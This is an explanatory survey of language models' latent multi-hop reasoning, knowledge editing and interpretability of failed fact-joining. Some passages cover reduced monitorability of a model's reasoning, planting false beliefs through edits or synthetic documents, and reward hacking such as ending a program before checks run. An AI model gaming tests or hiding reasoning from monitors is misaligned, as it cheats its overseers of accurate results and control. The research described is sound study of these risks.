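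Gemini's near-chance accuracy on four-hop questions is some evidence that it did not secretly reason on a third of the questions. A model that wrote out its steps would have little trouble with a fourth hop, so with that much hidden reasoning, Gemini should have got a good share of the four-hop questions right.

### A forecast from 2023

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would go on struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. To make this testable, he put two questions on Manifold, a prediction market, asking whether a model would be able to answer them by 2026:

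- What do you get if you add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death?
- Which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube?

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the first question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the second question, Gemini was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao was wrong and that both markets should resolve to "yes". He conceded that the rules probably weren't meant to allow example questions in the prompt, but he found a way to get Gemini to answer the harder question without them.

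Gao's questions had been public for three years, so they could have been in the models' training data. Greenblatt therefore wrote many more of each kind. Gemini scored 89.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on new questions of the first kind, but they scored only 36.0% and 7.3% on new questions of the second.

The difference between the two kinds of question is more informative than whether the forecast held. To add two numbers, a model can look up both in parallel, which small models trained from scratch could also do. The harder question also requires looking up an element from the sum, so that lookup has to wait until the sum is known. These models can recite the periodic table, yet the extra step cut Gemini's score by more than half and reduced Opus 4.5's to nearly zero.

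### From Belgrade back to Einstein

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Early results suggested that it could solve much longer mathematics problems without written reasoning than any earlier model. The researcher Rohan Subramani suspected that those problems were in Astra's training data, so he wrote 24 new prompts, most of them chains of facts. He gave them to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and told both to give the final answer as their first token.

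Four of the prompts are versions of one question, each with one more step than the last. In the shortest, the model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname and give the element with that atomic number. The next replaces Belgrade with "the farthest-downstream national capital situated on the Danube". The third replaces the Danube with the longest river flowing through Ulm, and the last replaces Ulm with Albert Einstein's birth city. Subramani left the answers out of his forum post so that future models wouldn't learn them from it.

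| Starting point | Lookups or steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The Danube and Ulm differ by only four correct answers, 35 against 31, which could easily be chance. This step may also add little difficulty, because texts about Ulm mention the Danube so often that the model may barely need a lookup.

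The drop from 62% to 20% is too large to be chance, even with only 20 attempts at the longest version. If the other steps had worked as well as before, Astra would have had to get Einstein's birthplace wrong two times out of three to score so low, which isn't credible for such a famous fact. More likely, the extra step at the start delayed the later ones until the model ran out of layers to do them in. This is another example of the compositionality gap, in a model that can handle most of the chain.

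Even the 20% may overstate how often Astra completed the full chain. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that guessed among the seven corresponding elements would be right about one time in seven. Four correct answers out of 20 are consistent with such guessing.

But these are repeated attempts at a single question, so they measure how reliably Astra answers that wording, and another chain of the same length might give a different result. In another of Subramani's questions, the model has to give the surname of a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra scored 100% on this question and on a longer version that identified the grain only through a country's flag and its national drink. Sol scored 0% and 5% on the two versions. Perhaps the added facts didn't lower Astra's score because the clues all belong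 to one familiar country.

Subramani's rough estimate is that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, though both failed completely at decoding a message in a simple cipher.

As with Gemini, it isn't certain that reasoning was really off. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no reasoning setting below "low". However, OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 answers Subramani collected from each model, and a model that was writing out hidden steps shouldn't have failed the Einstein version so often. OpenAI can also switch reasoning off internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with reasoning off, Astra could do a far wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that require an immediate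 numerical answer.

### Measuring latent reasoning in minutes

Counting hops works only for chains of facts. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measures difficulty by the time a person would need, which allows models to be compared across many kinds of task. The project, known as Think Fast, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming and puzzles. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

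A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results, which one can write as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *T* is the model's horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *T*, the success rate is 50%. Some of the human times came from real people, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times for many question sets.

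GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, but this is a loose estimate, with a 95% interval from under one minute to about an hour. Ward and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and they projected that it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Some of the questions test recall more than reasoning.

Within months, Astra was too capable for the measure to give a precise estimate. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, it scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 question sets used for the follow-up. The tests had too few tasks long enough for Astra to fail, which are needed to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The fitted curve was almost flat, falling from 80% success on one-minute tasks to 50% on tasks of two and a half hours. The margin of error for the 50% point ran from 13 minutes to far beyond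 the length of any task in the tests.

The researchers therefore added ten imaginary question sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. Overall, they judge that Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption. Adding a single imaginary set gives a horizon of more than an hour, and adding 20 gives between 13 and 28 minutes, depending on how long the tasks are. Nobody has tested whether Astra would fail every two-hour task. It fails many short ones, such as number puzzles that take a person under a minute, so the time a person needs is clearly not the only thing that makes a task hard for it. The 16 question sets that gave a usable horizon of their own had horizons from 15 seconds to over two hours. Their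 median is about four minutes, not much above GPT-5.5's overall figure, but it leaves out all the sets that Astra had mastered.

The tasks Astra can do reliably are much shorter. It succeeds 80% of the time at a task length of between one and two minutes, and adding the imaginary sets hardly changes this length.

The raw scores, which don't depend on such assumptions, improved much more on some tests than on others. On a test of chained lookups, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%, even with ten hops. The researchers class this test as abstract reasoning, so it probably supplies the facts in the prompt, as Greenblatt's tables did. That would explain why Astra can follow ten hops there but not six steps from Einstein. On ARC-AGI-1, which asks for the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares, the score rose from 28% to 92%. Sudoku improved only from 25% to 31%, and crosswords from 14% to 24%.

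Filler still helped Astra on some tasks, but not reliably. Counting to 500 raised its 77% score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, while counting to ten lowered its score by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming.

The UK government's AI Security Institute separately reached a similar estimate. On competition mathematics, it measured horizons of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, but warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. Subramani's questions were newly written, so they avoid this problem and are useful evidence that the improvement is real, even though there are few of them.

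### The dispute over the cause

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information alarmed safety researchers by reporting that the model is a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that several of them worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. OpenAI did find Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which weakens any safety argument that relies on reading that reasoning.

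OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth means the number of layers that a token passes through, counting repeats. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, loops through its 22 layers twice, so it has the same depth as an ordinary model with 44. Pachocki's statement therefore limits how much Astra could loop, but Astra may not loop at all. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, points out that OpenAI could instead have doubled the number of ordinary layers.

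Raschka thinks Astra probably loops, but that better training methods and data account for most of its success. The research he reviews shows modest reductions in computation from looping. In one comparison from September 2026, looped models needed 7% to 18% less computation in training to match ordinary ones. That evidence concerns general performance, though, and looping may help more with combining facts. Another study he describes found that looping improved models' answers to multi-step mathematics problems but didn't help them store more information.

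Subramani leans towards looping as the explanation. Doubling the depth seems too small a change to take a model from failing most two-hop questions to answering some with five steps. But a second pass through the same layers may help more than adding the same number of new ones, because it can reuse the facts those layers store, as in the small looped models. The model also carries its whole hidden state into the next pass, and that state holds far more information than the single word it could have written down.

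The evidence for this is circumstantial. Gemini 3 Pro was already much better than GPT-4, so looping can't be the only way to improve latent reasoning unless Gemini loops too. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert science questions, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. Better knowledge could explain much of that gain. If extra sequential steps explained all the gains, one would expect more progress on Sudoku, where each deduction depends on earlier ones.

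OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture isn't why Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. It found that this control increased along with the model's ability to answer without written reasoning, but it didn't identify the cause of either. Subramani takes the company's position to be that Astra is simply more intelligent, and objects that this doesn't explain what allows the model to retrieve more facts in sequence before it answers. A direct test would compare two versions of the model with the same training and depth, one looped and one not.

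## Edited facts whose consequences do not follow

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a trained model without retraining it, for instance when someone new takes office. It also tests whether the model has connected that fact to the rest of what it knows, because changing the fact should change every answer that depends on it.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that learned from text written while Boris Johnson was British Prime Minister. A developer then edits the model to name Rishi Sunak instead. After the edit, the answers should be as follows.

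| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the British Prime Minister? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is married to the British Prime Minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
| Where was the British Prime Minister born? | New York City | Southampton |
| Where was Boris Johnson born? | New York City | New York City |

The developer edits only the first fact. If the model already has the facts about whom Sunak married and where he was born, it has everything it needs to answer the second and third questions. The last question tests whether the edit changed more than it should have.

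The first question, which asks for the edited fact itself, is the least informative. Most editing methods adjust the model until it gives the new answer to that question or a close paraphrase, so a right answer shows that the adjustment worked but not that the model has connected the new fact to anything else.

### Ways to change a fact

The most targeted methods rewrite a small part of the network. One of them, ROME, treats an MLP layer as a table that turns a key into a value. The key is the list of numbers that the layer receives when the model reads "United Kingdom", and the value is what the layer adds to the hidden state. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, set out the calculation. If *W* is the layer's original weight matrix, *k*\* the key for the United Kingdom and *v*\* a value that makes the model write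 "Rishi Sunak", the edited layer turns any key *k* into:

*Wk* + *s*(*k*) × (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)

Here *s*(*k*) measures how closely *k* matches *k*\*. For the United Kingdom's own key it equals 1, so the output is exactly *v*\*. For unrelated keys it should be close to 0, so the edit leaves other facts unchanged. But the edit has little effect if the model identifies the United Kingdom in another way and produces a different key, or if it looks up the Prime Minister in another layer.

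MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once across several layers. MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning updates into more precise ones. A developer can also fine-tune the model on sentences stating the new fact, or on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assume it is true. The simplest option is to state the fact in the prompt without changing the weights.

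### The first measurements

Zhong and colleagues built chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, keeping only those where GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every fact. They then changed one or more facts in each chain. In one case, they changed the creator of the film *WALL-E* to James Watt and the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should then answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Each chain's question was worded three ways, and the model passed if it answered at least one correctly.

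Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the questions that combine facts. After MEMIT's edits, it recalled 96.2% of the changed facts but correctly answered only 7.0% of these questions. For 91.3% of the chains, it could recall every fact, so its compositionality gap grew from about 60% to at least 92%.

Zhong and colleagues also tested 1,868 cases based on real changes between 2021 and 2023, including the change from Johnson to Sunak. ROME inserted every new fact, yet accuracy on the joined questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. Written reasoning raised it only to 11.3%, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model. GPT-4o's failures, by contrast, almost disappeared when the model could write out its steps. With ROME, either the new fact often didn't come up even as a written step, or the edit disrupted the steps that followed. Accuracy with MEND was 38.2% when the model wrote out its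 reasoning.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, includes an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should now also:

- name Prince as Carminowe's sibling
- include Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do
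- include Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- give the same answers about "Prince Roger Nelson"
- still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling
- leave Prince's mother unchanged

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had passed a check of the relevant facts beforehand. The four models whose weights they edited averaged between 38% and 66%. Questions that used the alternative name raised these averages, because the models almost always answered them correctly. When ROME edited GPT-2, the model got 27% of the logical consequences right and 38% of each kind of two-hop question.

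When an edited model failed on a related fact, the edit had usually changed its answer without making it correct. In a sample of 200 failures from LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after edits with ROME, only about a fifth of the answers were the old ones. Another 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", and the rest were otherwise wrong or irrelevant.

### Stating the new fact in the prompt

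In another test, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. LLaMA's average score was 29 points higher with this prompt than with ROME. But with GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, ROME scored 54% on one type of two-hop question about recent facts, compared with 29% for the prompt.

Zhong and colleagues' alternative, MeLLo, stores the new facts in a separate list. The model splits a question into parts. For each part, it drafts an answer, retrieves the most similar fact from the list, and corrects the draft if the two conflict. On the real changes, GPT-J answered 85.9% of the joined questions this way, more than it had before any edit. MeLLo makes the model write out each step, so the result doesn't show that GPT-J could combine the new facts internally.

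MeLLo's scores fell when the list contained the edits for many questions, partly because it was harder to retrieve the right edit. *DeepEdit* (2024) identified another problem with tests of this kind. In a commonly used subset of 3,000 questions, 998 had correct answers that were changed by edits made for other questions. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024. The GPT-J results above come from applying the edits for one question at a time, so these conflicts don't affect them.

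### Why the edit misses the second lookup

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, traced some of these failures to which layers are edited. In their example, an edit changes the capital of Spain to Hartford. The model then answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital but "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. When a question names Spain, the model looks up the capital in early layers, which editing methods change. When the model has to work out "Spain" first, it looks up the capital in later layers, where the old fact remains. The small models trained from scratch also needed a separate copy of each fact to use as a second hop.

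He and colleagues tested this idea by using ROME at different depths in GPT-J, with prompts that encouraged an immediate answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers edited | New fact as first hop: direct question | New fact as first hop: two-hop question | New fact as second hop: direct question | New fact as second hop: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
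| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 made the model much worse at stating the new fact but better at using it as a second hop. A developer who chose between these layers by asking direct questions would therefore choose layer 5, which works less well for the second hop.

The 39.8% may overstate how well copying the edit into six layers solves the problem. When the edited fact is the second hop, its new answer is also the answer to the whole question, so a model that repeated this answer indiscriminately would score well. Other results suggest that this happened. The model's accuracy on the unedited first hop fell from 75% to 50%, and on a separate test the share of neighbouring facts that it left unchanged fell from 76% to 17%. Its writing also became repetitive.

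Newer benchmarks find the same gap. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports high success in inserting false facts but much lower accuracy on multi-hop questions about them, with a larger gap in smaller models. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) report a gap of up to 24 points. This is weak evidence, because they used GPT-2 models that scored poorly even on the edited facts, and some of the consequences they describe don't really follow. For example, they expect a change in the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship to change her husband's nationality.

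### Teaching a fact through thousands of documents

It is often unclear what follows from an edit, such as whether a year would still last 365 days if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, dealt with this by first writing a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new fact was true. They used a language model to turn the description into about 40,000 varied documents, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, a newer editing method related to ROME.

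They tested 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They judged how deeply the model held each fact in three ways:

- **Generality.** The model wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks mentioned the false temperature.
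- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states, and checked how these classified the new fact.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, so a larger model doesn't by itself make weight editing work. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences for AlphaEdit. Prompts did well on generality, but the model often abandoned the fact under pressure. Facts taught through documents usually passed both kinds of test, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe in inverse-cube gravity used it to solve physics problems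 but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

These results are much better than those on MQuAKE, but they measure a different ability. Slocum and colleagues let the model write at length, so it didn't have to combine facts internally. The documents also described some of the fact's implications, so the model may have learned some consequences from them instead of working them out. Documents of many kinds worked better than paraphrases of the original description, which fits the earlier evidence that models use a fact more flexibly when it has appeared in many contexts.

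Synthetic documents don't always have such broad effects. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' answers to closely related questions, but not their answers to more distant ones or their behaviour on other tasks.

A model may also be able to learn the general skill of accepting new facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by the fact it assumed. They then prompted the model with a new false fact and counted how often it used the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model still abandoned the fact more readily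 when challenged than a model trained on documents about that particular fact. Training it further not to cite the prompt raised its scores, but the researchers warn that training a model on what a test measures makes the test harder to trust.

### Does this apply to rules?

In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed 200 rules of mathematics and physics. In one, the geometric mean of two numbers became the square root of their sum instead of their product, so the answer for 16 and 9 should change from 12 to 5. After being edited with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new version 97% of the time when asked for what had been edited. It applied the rule correctly to numerical cases only 37% of the time, and was consistent across the formula, the description and the worked example only 20% of the time. Putting the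 rule in the prompt raised the last two figures to 53% and 27%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that formulas and descriptions depended most on early layers, and worked examples on middle layers. Their method edits each form in the layers it depends on most. Consistency rose to 86%, as one might expect, since the method edits all three forms that the measure covers. However, the model still applied the rule correctly only 64% of the time.

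The edited formulas are rules for calculation, so extending the result to rules of conduct is an inference. A shop might shorten its refund period from 30 days to 14 and edit its customer-service model to match. The model may answer "14 days" when asked, yet approve a refund on day 20 for a customer who never mentions the policy. As with the formulas, the model would have to apply the new rule to a case that doesn't state it. The risk is probably smaller if the shop puts the policy in the prompt and lets the model write out its reasoning.

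A rule of conduct may also be harder to replace than a fact. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in a test, for example by ending a program before the checks run. Models that learn to reward hack can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, but telling them during training that the exploit is acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable.

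The model passed tests of belief adapted from Slocum and colleagues. But after it learned to reward hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did influence later behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training can add a new association more reliably than it can override an old one. If so, replacing an established policy should be harder than introducing one where none existed, and even demanding questions about the new policy might not reveal the difference.

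Anthropic reports that it teaches its model Claude rules of conduct by combining demonstrations and reinforcement learning with synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. Each method reduced misbehaviour in unfamiliar test situations. In separate work, Anthropic found that two models trained on identical demonstrations could adopt different values, depending on which written specification they had been trained on first. A developer who changed only the documents would leave in place whatever the model had learned from demonstrations and rewards based on the old rule. These studies did not measure how strongly that earlier training would counteract the change.

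## What can be seen inside a model when facts are not joined

Every failure described so far was found by someone who asked the joined question and already knew the answer. Developers can't do this for every pair of facts or rules a model might need to combine, so looking inside the model for gaps would be useful. Interpretability research can do part of this. It can show in detail how a model joined two facts in a particular case, and sometimes that a failing model had the right information but didn't use it. It can also rank pairs of facts by how likely a model is to fail on them, though only somewhat better than chance.

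### From Dallas to Austin

The most detailed account of a model successfully joining facts comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

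To find out which, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal components that contributed to the answer and of how they affected one another. A model's own neurons are poor components for such a diagram, because one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore built the graph from a more readable imitation of the model:

1. Using a method set out in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a second network to imitate the output of the model's MLPs. It has 30 million features, artificial neurons that are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.
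2. They labelled features by looking at the texts in which each one became active.
3. They ran the sentence about Dallas. Wherever the imitation's output differed from the original's, they added an "error node" containing the difference. They didn't imitate the attention layers, and simply copied the original model's attention patterns for that sentence.
4. They calculated how strongly the active features affected each other and the answer, and removed the ones that contributed little.
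5. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the finished graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to make the model output "Austin". The researchers also found signs of a shortcut alongside these two steps, so even in this simple example the model doesn't rely only on joining facts.

The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

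In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state's features for another's. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model's output was "Sacramento". The sentence still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. The model must have derived the capital from its internal representation of the state. Swaps also worked with some places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

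### How much the graph leaves out

These graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They can't interpret the error nodes, and simplifying the graph by hand loses more detail. If the Texas features were missing from a graph, the method might have failed to find them.

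The graph's treatment of attention is a particular problem for two-hop questions, because attention has to carry information about Dallas or Texas to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. The graph copies the attention patterns, so it can show that this transfer happened but not why, and it would be of limited use for explaining a transfer that failed. Four months later, an Anthropic team that again included Lindsey (2025) introduced a way to break down attention too.

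Some of the tests are also weaker than they look, because the researchers hold the altered features fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted changes before that layer. The method doesn't guarantee changes in the model's final answer, such as the switch to Sacramento, so the researchers give those the most weight.

### What a failed join looks like

Biran and colleagues compared successes with failures in six open models, the largest being Llama 3 70B. In every failure they studied, the model answered both simple questions correctly but got the joined question wrong.

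Researchers can use a method called Patchscopes to see what a hidden state represents by inserting it into a separate prompt, as Yang and colleagues did with Mistral 7B. The prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung with a short description of each and ends with a placeholder, "x", which the inserted state replaces. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the state contained the bridge entity.

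The table shows how often the researchers could read the bridge entity at the end of the phrase that identifies it, and how often they could read the correct final answer at the last word of the question.

| Model | Bridge entity, successes | Bridge entity, failures | Final answer, successes | Final answer, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
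| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% | 52% |

The bridge entity is nearly as easy to find inside the model in failures as in successes, which suggests that many of these models had identified Lennon but still didn't answer "Yoko Ono". More surprisingly, in a third to two thirds of the failures, the right answer could be read from inside the model at the last word, but the model wrote something else.

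These figures may be too high or too low. The researchers inserted each state at every layer of the second prompt and sampled three texts each time, which gave the method many chances to produce the right name by accident. The method can also miss a name that is there, as it did in 14% to 29% of the cases where the model went on to write the correct answer.

*Hopping Too Late* reports that in four of the six models, the bridge entity became readable later in failures than in successes, by an average of 0.2 to 3 layers. In the other two, it became readable slightly earlier in failures. The timing looks more important alongside when information moves from the word "Imagine" to the end of the question. The researchers detected this transfer partly by blocking attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and checking whether the output changed.

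When Llama 3 8B succeeded, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the transfer showed up at layer 10.2. When it failed, the transfer came first, at layer 7.5 on average, and the bridge entity became readable only at layer 11.9. The model seems to have passed information on before identifying the entity the phrase referred to. The averages for LLaMA 2 7B and Llama 3 70B show the same reversal, but those for the other three models don't. The comparison is imperfect because the test counted any change to a wrong answer as a sign of transfer.

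*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work in which the correct answer was present inside the model, but later layers overemphasised the bridge entity until it outweighed that answer. This would explain why models so often answer "Denmark", the bridge entity, when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Letting lower layers reuse information from higher ones made the models substantially more accurate.

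### Repairing a failure by back-patching

Back-patching tests whether the bridge entity arrived too late for the second lookup. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it works as follows:

1. Run the question through the model and save the hidden state at one word after a late layer, for example layer 20.
2. Run the same question again. At an earlier layer, for example layer 8, replace that word's hidden state with the saved one.
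3. Let the model continue from there and see whether it now answers "Yoko Ono".
4. Repeat this with other pairs of layers, and count the failure as repairable if any pair gives the right answer.

Biran and colleagues tested back-patching separately at the word "Imagine" and at the last word of the question. It repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word. In Llama 3 70B, it repaired 57% at "Imagine" and 58% at the last word.

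These percentages are the best the method could achieve if it always chose the right pair of layers. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, has 3,160. With so many attempts, some right answers may be luck. A useful control would be to search the same way for a particular wrong answer, such as the spouse of another singer, and see how often it turns up. The researchers also report that back-patching kept the right answer in 100% of the successes, but this too requires only one pair of layers that works, so it doesn't show that back-patching is harmless in general.

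Not every repair supports the explanation that the bridge entity came too late. In LLaMA 2 13B, the repairs at "Imagine" worked best with states saved from lower layers, where the model is still identifying the performer. Biran and colleagues interpret these repairs as giving the model a second chance at the first lookup. The repairs at the last word fit the explanation better. They worked best when a state from an upper layer was copied back into a lower one, where the model could use facts that the upper layers may lack. In small models trained from scratch, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traced failures to facts missing from the upper layers.

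Back-patching is useful mainly for diagnosis. It isn't a practical repair, because only some pairs of layers work and the tester needs the right answer to recognise them. The researchers say written reasoning would be far more effective. Back-patching also leaves between a third and two thirds of the failures unexplained.

### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

The sequence from Imagine to Lennon to Ono may not hold for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE. MQuAKE is a benchmark for edited facts, but they used the original facts.

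On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average (at the last word), while the first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.6 (at the question's subject). A model that worked through the chain one step at a time would have to find the first bridge entity before the final answer.

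Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a question activates likely answers in the early layers, before the model has worked through the chain, and that later attention layers pick out the answer. They compare the early signal to intuition. When they disrupted the early layers at the last few words, the weaker GPT-J became much less likely to give the right answer, especially on questions with more hops. Llama 3 8B depended more on the question's subject.

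Patchscopes often produces noisy text when it reads early layers, so the answer could appear there by chance. The researchers filtered the output to reduce this problem, and the four-hop result for Llama 3 8B remained. An early answer could also be a shortcut, since the researchers explain shortcuts as cases where a model relies directly on this early signal.

They also examined failures where the model had answered every simple question correctly, 842 from GPT-J and 1,294 from Llama 3 8B. The later facts in the chain were harder to read in the early layers than in successes. In the late layers, the right answer was often no more prominent than the bridge entities. The model may therefore recall a fact readily when asked about it directly, but only weakly in the middle of a longer question.

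### Right answers with no visible bridge entity

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models often don't need the bridge entity, although testers who look for it assume they do. In Llama 3 3B, as described earlier, the logit lens shows a word's opposite in English before the model gives it in Spanish, but it doesn't show a film's director before the model gives the director's birth year.

To measure the difference, the researchers recorded how highly the lens ranked the intermediate answer among all possible next words. They converted its best rank in any layer into a score, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. Across the 12 tasks where the model got enough joined questions right, 82% of the correctly answered questions showed either a clear intermediate answer (a score of at least 0.5) or almost no trace of one (a score below 0.1).

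The best predictor of the route was how the model represents the words involved. A model stores one list of numbers for each token it can read and another for each token it can write. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single list of numbers, the shift, that would turn any input into its answer:

answer ≈ input + shift

Researchers fitted a single shift, added to the numbers that represent each input inside the model, to 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked for a task, the less the model tended to show an intermediate answer. Adding the same shift to the numbers for each film title gets close to the director's birth year, so the model may not need to identify the director. No single shift works well when the task is to give the Spanish opposite of an English word, and the model finds the English opposite first.

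The quality of this fit accounted for 65% of the variation in the bridge signal between tasks, and for 61% to 75% in four other models with up to 13 billion parameters. But the comparison covered only 12 tasks, and the figure for Llama 3 3B fell to 30% when the researchers read the hidden states with a version of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. The pattern is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that the arrangement of the words causes the model to use a particular route.

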